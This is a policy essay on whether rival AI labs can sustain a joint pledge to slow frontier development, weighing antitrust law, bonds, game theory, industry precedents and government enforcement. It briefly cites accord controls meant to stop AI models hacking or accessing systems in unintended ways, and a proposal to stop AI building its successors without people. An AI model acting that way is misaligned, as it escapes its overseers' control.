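The plaintiffs live in Florida and California and pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini, according to Law360's *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*. They want to represent everyone in the United States who has bought an individual subscription to these services since 12 September. Arab48's *دعوى أميركية تتهم عمالقة الذكاء الاصطناعي بالتواطؤ لإبطاء التطوير* (2026) reports that they allege customers are harmed by paying for products that will improve more slowly than they would if each company set its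 own pace.

The plaintiffs don't object to a lab slowing down by itself. *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports that they also don't object to labs asking Congress for regulation or an antitrust exemption. In the complaint, as quoted by CBS News, they argue that rivals may not "decide among themselves that competition is too dangerous". This argument is close to the Supreme Court's reasoning about the engineers. It doesn't require the plaintiffs to show that the danger is imaginary, and Stan notes that they don't allege that it is.

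The plaintiffs' evidence consists of executives' public statements and press reports. According to Stan, the complaint cites no internal documents, confidential witnesses or meeting minutes. The plaintiffs also use Amodei's and Altman's public remarks about a waiver as evidence of intent, inferring that the companies knew the legal risk and went ahead. If that argument succeeds, labs will have a reason to stop asking in public what the law allows.

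The plaintiffs want triple damages, a jury trial and an injunction against joint limits on computing power, training, release dates and the pace of development. Each company could still take its own precautions, but the injunction would rule out most of the obligations a pledge might contain.

### How strong is the complaint?

Plaintiffs must first show that an agreement plausibly exists. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), telephone customers claimed that regional companies had agreed to stay out of one another's territories. The Supreme Court dismissed the case because the companies could each have made that decision independently. Judges have applied this test since.

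On the public record, the companies could well have decided independently, since nobody named an amount or a date. The clearest match between two companies was the promise to admit embedded evaluators, which does not limit output. The employees' July petition is also weak evidence of an agreement, because it asked the government to act, and American law generally protects people who lobby together. Amodei's request for a waiver can even count against the plaintiffs, since it suggests the most sensitive conversations had not yet happened.

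Harm may be just as hard to prove. The plaintiffs would need to show that a model was later or worse because of the agreement. OpenAI's summer slowdown came before the alleged deal, and Anthropic presented its later delay as its own decision.

The companies' main weakness is the private talks that OpenAI has confirmed. If the case survives a motion to dismiss, the plaintiffs can demand emails and notes from those meetings. These records might cover only work on testing standards, or they might include discussion of how fast to develop AI.

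The case had moved only a little by early December. The court had not certified a class by 3 October (Levine, 2026, *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Sued Over Alleged AI Slowdown*). SpaceXAI then tried to separate itself from the other defendants and to invoke arbitration, which usually means private hearings for individual customers instead of a class action. The plaintiffs opposed this on 27 October (Koenig, 2026, *AI Users Say SpaceXAI Can't Split, Arbitrate Slowdown Suit*). *SpaceXAI Can't Sever Claims In AI Antitrust Class Action* (Mathur-Ashton, 2026) reported on 16 November that the judge had refused to let SpaceXAI separate itself. That decision did not settle whether there had been an agreement, and no ruling on that question was publicly known.

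Meanwhile, nonprofits are suing the same companies for the opposite result. On 12 November they asked a California state court to freeze what they called the "insane" development of advanced AI, according to Atkins (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Suit To Halt 'Insane' AI Development*. The plaintiffs include Public Citizen and the Alliance for Secure AI, and Meta is also a defendant. HeadTopics' *Advocacy groups sue Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX* explains that the plaintiffs rely on a state law against unfair competition and accuse the companies of endangering public health. A company that stopped work under a court order would not be conspiring with anyone. But if all five companies settled by agreeing to slow down together, the antitrust problem would return.

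### Ways to get permission

No American official has a general power to grant the waiver from the Sherman Act that Amodei wants. The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can decide not to sue, but customers and state attorneys general could still sue.

Informal encouragement from officials doesn't protect companies either. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum* (1940), oil companies that had propped up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known and approved. The Supreme Court said the companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had "winked at" the plan. The White House reportedly told three labs to settle safety standards among themselves, but the labs could not safely treat that as permission to agree on how fast to develop AI.

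| Route | What it covers | Protection from private suits | Has a lab sought it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Business review letter | One proposed plan | None | No request known |
| New federal guidelines | General types of cooperation | Slight | Yes, Anthropic in 2024 |
| National Cooperative Research and Production Act | Joint research and testing | Rule of reason, and single damages if the venture registers | None known for a slowdown |
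| Defense Production Act agreement | Plans the government approves for national defence | Strong, within the approved plan | No request known |
| New act of Congress | Whatever Congress chooses | As much as Congress grants | Amodei wants a waiver |

A business review letter tells companies whether the Justice Department currently intends to challenge a plan. In 2000 the department cleared an electricity research institute's proposal for sharing information about cyber threats. *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations* (Felstead, 2026) suggests that the department could invite labs to apply. The labs would have to describe their plan in detail, and an unfavourable answer would be useful evidence for anyone who later sued them. OpenAI has said that it sees no need for a waiver, so it has little reason to apply.

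General guidelines would help more companies but give them less certainty. The Justice Department and the FTC had joint guidelines on cooperation among competitors from 2000, but withdrew them in December 2024. Anthropic had asked regulators that year to explain which kinds of safety coordination were lawful. Andrew Ferguson, who voted against the withdrawal, later became the FTC's chair. In 2026 the two agencies opened a public inquiry into new guidance, and Felstead reports that several commenters asked for protection for AI safety work. He wants the guidelines to specify when the rule of reason applies to a pause.

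The National Cooperative Research and Production Act already guarantees the rule of reason for joint research. A venture that notifies the government also faces single rather than triple damages. Felstead thinks well-drafted safety projects could qualify, but the act excludes agreements that restrict output, so it would cover shared tests but not a slowdown. The act's protection for standards organisations would help SAFA, the body three labs are planning, more than the labs, because it mainly covers the organisation rather than the companies taking part.

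The Defense Production Act offers the most complete antitrust protection available without a new law. Section 708 lets the president approve voluntary agreements among companies to help provide for national defence, and protects those companies from antitrust liability for acts within the agreement. The attorney general must first find that no less restrictive plan would work, and officials supervise the meetings. The government used section 708 in 2020 to let companies coordinate medical supplies during the pandemic. Governments have mostly wanted such agreements to increase supply, so an agreement to slow down would be unusual. It would also need the approval of President Trump, who has rejected calls for AI regulation.

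Congress could remove most of the doubt. In 2015 it granted an antitrust exemption to companies that share information about cyber threats. Felstead proposes changing the research act to permit limits on output that are demonstrably tied to a risk, such as a newly found dangerous capability. Each limit would be public, temporary and open to review. He considers this the cleanest solution. But Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, told a hearing that "there is no world" in which he would exempt such powerful companies, according to Huamani. Democrats won control of Congress in November and have stressed the need to regulate AI, HeadTopics reports. They may prefer to order labs to take precautions. Since obeying a law is not a conspiracy, that would avoid the antitrust problem.

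### Europe and the United Kingdom

Labs that sell in Europe would also have to comply with European competition law, wherever they signed the pledge. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union forbids, among other things, agreements that limit "technical development", and companies that break it can be fined up to 10 percent of their worldwide revenue. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete in cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. Daimler avoided a fine by revealing the agreement.

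EU law allows such a restriction if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves enough competition. In 1999 the Commission used this exception to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop selling their least efficient models. It estimated that the benefits to society were more than seven times the extra cost to buyers. This is a better precedent for a pledge than any American case, though energy savings are much easier to estimate than a reduction in the chance of catastrophe.

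British law has a similar ban and a similar exception. A minister can also exclude an agreement from the ban for "exceptional and compelling reasons of public policy". The government did this in 2020 so that supermarkets could coordinate food supplies.

### Could anyone collect the bonds?

If a court held the pledge unlawful, the signers probably couldn't enforce their bonds either. American judges won't order someone to do precisely what antitrust law forbids, but they may enforce a lawful bargain connected with it. In *Kelly v. Kosuga* (1959), an onion buyer refused to pay, arguing that the sale was part of a scheme to keep onions off the futures market. The Supreme Court made him pay because he had received real onions at a fair price. The result would have been different if the seller had sued to enforce the promise to keep onions off that market.

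A judge would probably refuse to enforce a bond that a lab forfeits for training a model too soon, because it penalizes the lab for competing. A fee that the lab owes its evaluators is more like the debt in Kelly v. Kosuga (1959), where the Supreme Court made a buyer pay for onions he had received even though he argued that the sale was part of an agreement that violated antitrust law. The drafters should therefore put the evaluators' access and pay in a separate contract, which could remain in force even if a court struck down the limit on speed.

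The custodian would already hold the money, so a lab would have to sue to get it back. American judges often refuse to help either side of an illegal bargain, which might leave the deposit with the custodian. In antitrust cases, however, they have sometimes let a party sue over an agreement it had signed. The lab would have a better chance in England. In *Patel v Mirza* (2016), the UK Supreme Court let a man recover £620,000 that he had paid for bets on inside information, because nobody had placed the bets. English courts are more likely than American ones to enforce a large bond if the pledge is lawful, but they could also be more likely to make the custodian return the money if the pledge is illegal.

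The custodian might also be liable. In 2015 the EU's highest court upheld fines on AC-Treuhand, a Swiss consultancy that had organised meetings and provided other services for chemical cartels, even though it did not sell the chemicals. Sending disputes to arbitration would not avoid these problems, because European courts must set aside awards that conflict with EU competition law, and American courts can refuse to enforce awards that violate antitrust law.

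Uncertainty weakens a bond even before anyone goes to court. Call the chance that a forfeiture would survive a legal challenge *r*. The rule for deterring a cheat then becomes

*p* × *r* × *B* > *g*.

In the five-lab game, with a 50 percent chance of detection, the smallest sufficient bond rises from 4 to 16 if the labs think a forfeiture has only a one-in-four chance of being upheld. If they are sure it would fail, no bond is large enough.

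The drafters could promise to return all deposits if a court struck down the pledge, which might persuade nervous labs to sign. But a lab facing forfeiture would then have a reason to challenge the pledge in court. A safer pledge would take effect only after Congress exempted it or the government approved it under the Defense Production Act. A favourable letter from the Justice Department would be easier to get, but it would leave the bonds open to challenge.

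## Have comparable pledges among rival firms held without a government?

If courts won't enforce the bonds, labs will keep a pledge only if each gains more by keeping it than by breaking it. Some agreements among rival companies have lasted for years on those terms. But the longest-lasting safety agreements also had a regulator, an insurer or a court behind them, and their members were competing for ordinary profits rather than for a lead that might end the competition.

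### How repetition can replace a court

Suppose the labs play the five-lab game every month and see at the end of each month who raced. All five pledge to hold back until one of them races, and from then on they all race. While every lab keeps the pledge, each gets 2 a month. A lab that breaks it gets 4 that month and 0 afterwards.

Let δ be the value to a lab of a payoff next month, as a fraction of the same payoff now. Keeping the pledge is worth 2 + 2δ + 2δ² and so on, which adds up to 2/(1 − δ). The pledge therefore holds when

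2/(1 − δ) ≥ 4,

or when δ is at least one half. If the others take two months to notice, the cheat gets 4 twice, and δ must be at least 0.71. If they take *n* months, the condition is δⁿ ≥ 1/2.

δ has to allow for the chance that the game ends, as well as for how much a company values future profit. A healthy company values next month's profit at around 99 percent of this month's, which by itself makes the condition look easy to meet. But if there is a one-in-ten chance each month that somebody wins the race for good, δ can't be higher than 0.9. The last column of the table assumes that this chance is the same every month and is the only reason to discount the future.

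| Months before the others notice | Smallest δ | Shortest time the labs must expect the race to last |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 months |
| 2 | 0.71 | 3.4 months |
| 3 | 0.79 | 4.8 months |
| 6 | 0.89 | 9.2 months |
| 12 | 0.94 | 17.8 months |

With monthly checks, the pledge could hold even if the labs expected the race to end within six months. If cheating stayed hidden for a year, the pledge could hold only if they expected the race to last another year and a half.

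This reasoning fails when the prize is decisive, because the winner no longer needs the others' cooperation. Suppose δ is 0.95, so that keeping the pledge is worth 40 in total, and cheating brings 4 at once plus a one-in-ten chance of a permanent lead. The lab will cheat if it values that lead at more than 360, nine times the value of keeping the pledge. A lab that expects to control the most important technology in history may well value it that highly. A known end date also undermines cooperation. Labs have no future cooperation to lose in the last month, so they will cheat then. Because they expect this, they will also cheat the month before, and so on back to the start.

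Even when δ is high enough, the calculation shows only that the pledge can hold, because all five labs racing every month is also an equilibrium. The threat to race forever is also hard to believe, since after a few bad months all five would prefer to return to the pledge.

### Chemical companies without an iron fist

The American chemical industry tried a pledge with almost no penalties. After a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the public blamed the whole industry. Favourable opinion of it fell from 30 percent in 1980 to 14 percent in 1990, and polls showed that most people didn't distinguish one chemical company from another. In 1989 the industry's main trade association created Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt.

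Responsible Care had ten principles and six codes, with more than 100 management practices. The codes required certain procedures but set no targets for cutting pollution. Each company graded its own progress and sent the result to the association, signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so when King and Lenox examined the results in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000).

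King and Lenox used emissions that 3,606 factories reported to the government between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity and compared each factory with others of similar size in the same line of business. They found no evidence that members reduced pollution faster than other companies. Companies that polluted more than their peers were more likely to be members.

Their explanation is that membership worked as a smoke screen, because dirty and clean companies could point to the same codes and outsiders couldn't tell the two apart. A vague pledge among labs would carry the same risk, since the lab with the weakest safeguards would gain the most from signing the same text as the most careful lab.

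The study measured routine emissions, so it can't show whether the codes prevented accidents. It also can't fully separate the effect of joining from other differences between members and non-members, although King and Lenox controlled for lasting differences in one version of the analysis.

In 2005 the association made outside certification mandatory. Li, Khanna and Vidovic's *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* compared members with non-members at 1,136 facilities between 1996 and 2010 and found that certification had no statistically significant effect on accidents. Serious accidents are rare, so the study could have missed a modest benefit, but the result is a reason not to expect much from auditors alone. The industry's own report, the American Chemistry Council's *Responsible Care Safety By The Numbers* (2026), gives a total of over 2,000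 outside audits since 2004 and a 24 percent fall since 2017 in the most serious class of process accidents. It has no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of that fall the programme caused.

King's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* (Tuck School of Business) lists three features of more effective programmes: pressure from campaigners or the threat of regulation, impartial checks on compliance, and a forum where members can revise the rules. Responsible Care had the forum from the beginning, with thousands of meetings a year, but lacked impartial checks for more than a decade.

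### Nuclear operators and the regulator behind them

American nuclear companies built a stronger system after the accident at Three Mile Island in March 1979. By the end of that year they had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, and every nuclear plant operator in the country joined. About every two years, a team of institute staff and engineers from other companies inspects each plant and grades it from 1 to 5. The grades are confidential, but the chief executives see them at an annual meeting, where a poor grade embarrasses an executive in front of the people whose opinion matters most to him.

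The political scientist Joseph Rees studied the institute in *Hostages of Each Other* (1994). The title describes the companies' main reason to cooperate, which is that another serious accident anywhere could turn the public against all of them. They also depend on each other financially, because the law requires every American reactor's owner to contribute to the damages after a major accident, up to a limit of more than $150 million per reactor.

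The institute also relies on more powerful outsiders. The industry's insurer requires membership and charges less for plants with good grades, and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission can close a plant. According to King and Lenox, the institute had twice disclosed its own assessment to the commission, which then made an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown.

The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania shows how much the institute needed that help. The institute criticised the plant privately for years, with little effect. In 1987 the commission learned that operators had been sleeping on duty and closed the plant. The company's leaders left only after that, when the institute blamed senior management in a letter to the board.

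American reactors have since become much more reliable, producing about 56 percent of their maximum output in 1980 and around 90 percent since the early 2000s. The institute was not solely responsible, because the commission tightened its rules over the same years and owners earned more from plants that ran without interruption.

Nuclear operators also had less to fear from sharing secrets. Most were regional monopolies in 1979, so learning another company's best methods did little to help an operator take its customers. Frontier labs compete for the same customers and engineers.

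### How long do cartels last?

Cartels are an especially good test of self-enforcement, because their members can't go to court and governments try to break them up. In *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006), the economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow found that cartels lasted about five years on average across the studies they reviewed, though many fell apart within a year or two and others survived for decades. These figures cover only cartels that left records, so they probably miss some that failed quickly and some that nobody ever discovered.

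Cheating destroyed some cartels, but new competitors and disagreement over how to change the terms when the market changed were bigger problems. A pledge among AI labs would face both problems, because the labs have capable competitors outside the group and the technology changes every few months.

Levenstein and Suslow's *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2011) covers about 80 international cartels from recent decades. Two findings bear on the calculation above. Cartels were more likely to fail when their members had reasons of their own to value the future less, such as financial trouble. A lab that is running out of money would likewise be a risky partner. Cartels that punished suspected cheats were also more likely to collapse than those with a plan for compensating one another. The punishment may not have caused the collapse, since a cartel that has to punish is probably in trouble already.

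The makers of lysine, an amino acid used in animal feed, had such a plan. From 1992 to 1995, the five main producers reported their monthly sales to Ajinomoto, which was one of them. A company that had exceeded its share by the end of the year was supposed to buy an amount of lysine equal to the excess from those that had sold less. Labs could use a similar rule, under which a lab that used a new model a week too early would have to wait an extra week the next time. The lysine cartel ended because an executive at one of the companies had been secretly recording its meetings for the FBI.

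### Clothing brands in Bangladesh

Clothing brands that bought from Bangladesh first tried a conditional pledge and then a binding one. In December 2010, a fire at a factory that supplied several Western brands killed 29 people. PVH, the American owner of Calvin Klein and Tommy Hilfiger, signed a memorandum on fire safety with unions and labour groups in March 2012. It provided for independent inspections but would reportedly take effect only after four brands had signed. The German retailer Tchibo signed that September. Gap joined the talks but then announced its own programme instead, and the memorandum remained two signatures short.

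Another fire killed at least 112 people in November 2012, but the quorum was still not met. On 24 April 2013, the Rana Plaza building collapsed and killed more than 1,100 people, most of them garment workers. Within about three weeks, large brands including H&M had signed the Accord on Fire and Building Safety in Bangladesh, which drew heavily on the earlier memorandum. More than 200 brands eventually joined, and the Accord covered about 1,600 factories.

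The Accord bound the brands that signed it for five years. Independent engineers inspected the factories and published what they found. The brands had to make sure their suppliers could afford the repairs, and to stop buying from any factory that refused to make them. A factory that one brand dropped for this reason lost all the other signers as customers too.

Unions could take a brand to arbitration, and in 2016 two global union federations did so twice. They accused two brands, whose names stayed confidential, of failing to make suppliers finish repairs on time or to help pay for them. Both brands settled after the arbitrators agreed to hear the cases. One paid $2.3 million in early 2018, most of it for repairs.

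The effect of the binding terms is harder to judge. Walmart, Gap and other North American retailers refused to join the Accord, partly because they feared lawsuits, and set up an alliance that gave unions no such right to arbitration. Both groups used independent inspections and jointly refused to buy from dangerous factories. By about the end of 2018, both reported that their factories had fixed roughly nine-tenths of the faults found in the first inspections. The alliance closed that year, but the Accord has continued through successor agreements, which many brands have signed and which now also cover Pakistan.

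No regulator enforced the Accord, but it depended on courts, which can make a company obey an arbitrator. It also required fairly little of its signers. The largest brands paid at most $500,000 a year towards its running costs, and no brand had to sell fewer clothes.

The 2012 memorandum is the closest precedent for labs. Its terms were reasonable, but it needed four signatories to take effect and only two companies signed in a year. The Rana Plaza collapse then prompted brands to sign, and they could do so quickly because most of the drafting was already done.

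### Did AI companies keep the promises they made to the White House?

In July 2023, seven AI companies made eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on subjects such as testing, security and public reporting. Eight more companies joined that September, and Apple followed in July 2024. The government set no penalties and did not check what the companies did.

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) divides the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two of the researchers independently scored all sixteen companies on each question, using only what the companies had published by the end of 2024. They agreed 76 percent of the time and settled their disagreements by discussion with their co-authors.

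The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI came first with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80, Google with 77 and Microsoft with 73. Amazon and Meta each had 67, and Apple came last with 13. The top six were the six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for safety work. They averaged 74 percent, while the other ten averaged 41.

| Promise | Companies that met it, or average score |
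|---|---|
| Report what the model can do | 16 of 16 |
| Share information with the government | 2 of 16 |
| Help citizens understand the technology | 0 of 16 |
| Protect the model's weights from theft | 17% on average |
| Label AI-generated sound and images | 92% on average |

(For the security of model weights, the paper also gives an average of 22.9 percent. That can't be right if, as it reports, eleven companies scored zero and none scored above two-thirds.)

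The high score for labelling somewhat overstates compliance, because half of the companies made no models that produce sound or images and so passed automatically. Similarly, a lab could comply with a pledge to limit the largest training runs simply because it wasn't planning one.

A low score may reflect secrecy rather than a broken promise, especially on security, where companies have good reasons to say little. The scores also can't show whether the commitments changed what companies did. For example, companies were already likely to advertise what their models could do. Wang and colleagues point out that the commitments were often worded so vaguely that companies and the public could disagree about what they required.

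### What happened to the Seoul commitments?

The next set of promises was more specific. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies each agreed to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. Four more companies joined later, according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. Signers also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below limits they had set themselves.

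Twelve of the twenty signers had published a framework by December 2025. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists six that had published nothing similar: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu. IBM had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. According to Zhang and colleagues, none of the three Chinese signers had complied. They also cite a survey in which only three of thirteen Chinese developers had published results from their risk tests.

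Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine large developers up to 3 June 2026. Seven had signed at Seoul, and five of those had published frameworks: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Mistral and Zhipu, now called Z.ai, still had not, more than a year after the deadline. According to the index, Anthropic and Meta had put most of their frameworks into practice and the other three were still doing so, but this assessment rests partly on the companies' own accounts. xAI had thresholds for dangerous abilities but no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release.

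All five leading American labs kept the promise to publish, which a new Californian law also required by 2026. They did less well on the promise that might have slowed them down. The index finds that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause as their models approached dangerous thresholds, and that some cited their competitors' behaviour. Anthropic's decision in February 2026 not to pause unless it had a significant lead is hard to reconcile with the Seoul wording.

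The index comes from an organisation that wants governments to restrain AI. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) notes that several of the seven reviewers are known for their concern about the technology. Mistral replied that the index penalises companies whose models anyone can download and inspect. These are fair reasons to discount the letter grades, but it is easy to check whether a company has published a document or deleted a promise.

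The labs have one agreement with each other that may be working. Members of the Frontier Model Forum, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, agreed to share information about security flaws, threats to their models and dangerous new capabilities. In February 2026 the forum announced that members had done so, but it did not say who had shared what. Such an agreement is easier to sustain than a slowdown, because a member that shares a warning gives up little and can expect useful warnings in return.

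### What the lasting agreements had in common

| Condition | Nuclear institute | Bangladesh Accord | Long-lived cartels | Responsible Care in the 1990s | Labs in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Somebody else checks each member | Yes | Yes | Often | No | Partly: evaluators at two labs |
| A cheat soon loses something | Yes | Yes | Often | No | No |
| Members can adjust the rules | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Partly: a standards body is planned |
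| Outsiders can't easily spoil it | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | Partly | No |
| Members expect to go on competing | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear |
| Public authority helps to enforce it | Yes: a regulator | Yes: courts | No | Barely | No |

The pattern is suggestive at best, because it rests on a handful of well-documented cases. The first two conditions distinguish the agreements that changed behaviour from Responsible Care. The labs have made some progress on the first since October, when METR's team moved into Anthropic. Before that, Rost found, the only check on the companies' commitments was their own reporting. But nobody yet has the job of ruling on whether a lab has broken a promise to its rivals, and a lab found to have broken one would not lose a deposit.

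A shared reputation helps bring companies together but doesn't ensure that they keep their pledges. Chemical companies, nuclear operators and clothing brands each acted after a disaster that led the public to blame their whole industry. The nuclear operators and clothing brands soon accepted independent inspections, but the chemical companies took more than a decade to require outside checks. The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 damaged the labs' reputation in a similar way, though far less severely, and has so far led to evaluators and talks about standards but no joint limit on speed. Concern for reputation can also drive members out, as it did in the banking alliance when powerful people began to attack members for belonging.

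Cartels show that rivals can restrain one another for years without any public authority. But cartel members share a profit that grows when they cooperate, and a member that cheats for a month gains only a month's extra sales. Brands and nuclear operators were in the same position. None of these companies thought that a few months of secret effort might put it permanently ahead of the rest. If the labs' leaders believe that about AI, the record of other industries is a poor guide and probably too optimistic.

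## What could a government add, and would it be enough?

If a lab breaks the pledge, its rivals can punish it only by taking its bond or returning to the race, and a lab that expects a permanent lead may accept both. A government can demand the lab's records, order it to stop, and bind competitors that never signed. It could support a pledge in four ways, each requiring different powers.

| What the government does | Effect on the labs | What it can't do alone |
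|---|---|---|
| Permits the pledge | They can sign it and forfeit bonds lawfully | Make anyone sign |
| Punishes false claims of compliance | A lab that races must admit it or risk a penalty | Stop a lab from leaving openly |
| Enforces the terms | A signer that races faces a fine or an order to stop | Bind labs that never signed |
| Imposes the same duty on every lab | No domestic lab can gain by staying out | Bind labs abroad |

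A government could give labs legal permission to make these pledges, which would probably require an antitrust exemption. Permission matters mainly because a bond does little to deter cheating if labs expect a court to return the money. But permission alone doesn't reduce what a lab could gain by cheating.

### Punishing a lab that lies about the pledge

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) can act against companies that deceive their customers. It has to show that a claim was likely to mislead reasonable customers and affect their choices, but not that the company meant to deceive. Cato Institute's *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* notes that labs' public safety commitments could give the FTC grounds to punish labs that break them. A lab that announced it was observing a waiting period while its researchers used the new model would run the same risk.

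The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deceptive claim, though. It must first obtain an order against further deception, and can then seek more than $50,000 for each violation of the order. Facebook accepted such an order over its privacy claims in 2012 and paid $5 billion for violating it in 2019, but a race between labs could be over in less than seven years. Only the FTC can sue under that law, so the other signers would have to rely on an agency whose commissioners the president appoints.

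California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, also requires labs to do what they say. It applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. Each must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, comply with it, and not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from 1 January 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Illinois's SB 315 is a third state law on frontier AI safety.

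Labs could use these laws to strengthen a pledge. If each signer wrote the waiting period into its published framework, California could penalise a lab that ignored it. But SB 53 lets each lab decide how strict its framework is and change it later, provided the lab publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. thezvi points out that Anthropic wrote a separate document to comply with SB 53, alongside its Responsible Scaling Policy. A lab with two such documents could leave its most demanding promises out of the one the state enforces.

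The penalties are also tiny for a frontier lab. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic took in $1 million in revenue about every 11 minutes. A state would need to find thousands of violations for the penalties to match the billions a lab might gain by cheating.

The European Union's AI Act allows larger fines. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them, reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. These duties began in August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3 percent of the previous year's worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. Anthropic's 2025 revenue was $4.59 billion, so its maximum fine in 2026 would be about $138 million. The Commission can also restrict a model or withdraw it from the European market, which might worry a lab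 more than the fine.

A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, gives developers one way to show that they comply with the act. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google signed it, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused. Meta still has to obey the act but can choose how to comply. No such law applies to a mutual pledge, so a lab that refuses to sign one has no obligation under it.

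California also adopted two laws on AI auditors, SB 813 and AB 1405, in September 2026. Public rules for auditors could help a custodian, which would otherwise have to persuade five suspicious companies that an evaluator was competent and independent. But the American and European rules mostly concern how carefully a lab develops its models, and none of them limits how fast it can develop them.

### The White House Accord

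The federal government's agreement with the labs is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six executives signed the one-page "White House Accord on Super Intelligence: Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". According to Tom's Hardware's *Top AI tech executives promise to ‘self-police’ AI development*, the six were Sundar Pichai of Google's parent Alphabet, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Jensen Huang of Nvidia. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, attended the meeting but did not sign.

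The text begins from the principle that "every company is responsible for developing its own technology safely". Each signer promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the capabilities and alignment of its models during training and use, in areas such as cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats. They must also ensure that models do not hack or access systems in unintended ways.
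2. An internal team makes sure that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees all this, receives reports from the internal teams and the outside auditors, and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards and best practices. In the closing passage, quoted in the Tribune's *Trump-Tech czars sign morally binding accord on super intelligence*, the signers write that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time. They add that they are committed to the steps whether or not a law requires them.

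The accord has no legal force. When reporters asked Trump whether it was binding, he replied, "I think it's morally binding," according to Common Dreams' *'As Dangerous As It Is Absurd'* (2026). Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it also provides no common auditor or single testing method. Each company can therefore hire a different auditor who applies a different standard, so its rivals would learn little from a favourable report. The Cato Institute likes this flexibility but asks who would decide whether a company's controls are "robust" and what would happen to a new lab that never signed.

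On 3 December, officials and the companies set some dates, which CNA (2026) lists from a White House statement.

| Step | Date |
|---|---|
| Form the internal team and hire an outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting the controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for the controls | 31 January 2027 |
| Have the board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027, but companies only "will aim to" do so |

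The accord's dates make it easier to check. By early January, outsiders should be able to ask each company who its auditor is, and a false answer might count as deception. But the accord isn't a mutual conditional pledge, because no signer's duty depends on what another does. A company could also meet every date without slowing down.

The accord could also fade when the presidency changes. After Trump won the 2024 election, a reporter asked sixteen companies whether they would keep the voluntary commitments they had made to President Biden. Only some explicitly said they would, and Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, according to FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here*.

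### Amodei's outline for a law

In his November essay, two months after signing the accord, Amodei argued that voluntary promises were not enough because "the defection of one company" would endanger the public even if most frontier companies took proper care. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that he concluded only a legal requirement could ensure that every company complied. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he compared such a requirement to the rules for aviation and medicines, and that he would apply it only to frontier companies.

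| Principle | What the law would do |
|---|---|
| Risk assessment | Require an assessment whenever a company starts training a frontier model or using one internally, and disclosure of serious incidents |
| Testing | Have government agencies or licensed testers examine models, with power to block releases, training and internal use |
| Embedded evaluators | Give outsiders roughly employee-like access at every frontier company, as bank supervisors have |
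| Speed limit | Prevent AI from building its successors without people, perhaps through a compulsory waiting period |
| Pacing | Block models that pass capability thresholds unless safety has improved to match |

The last principle comes closest to a joint limit on speed. Amodei prefers it to a cap on computing power and would let a qualified agency set the thresholds, but he proposes no numbers. The power to block internal training may matter more than any fine, because a signer could choose to risk losing its bond but would find it much harder to continue a training run after an agency ordered it to stop.

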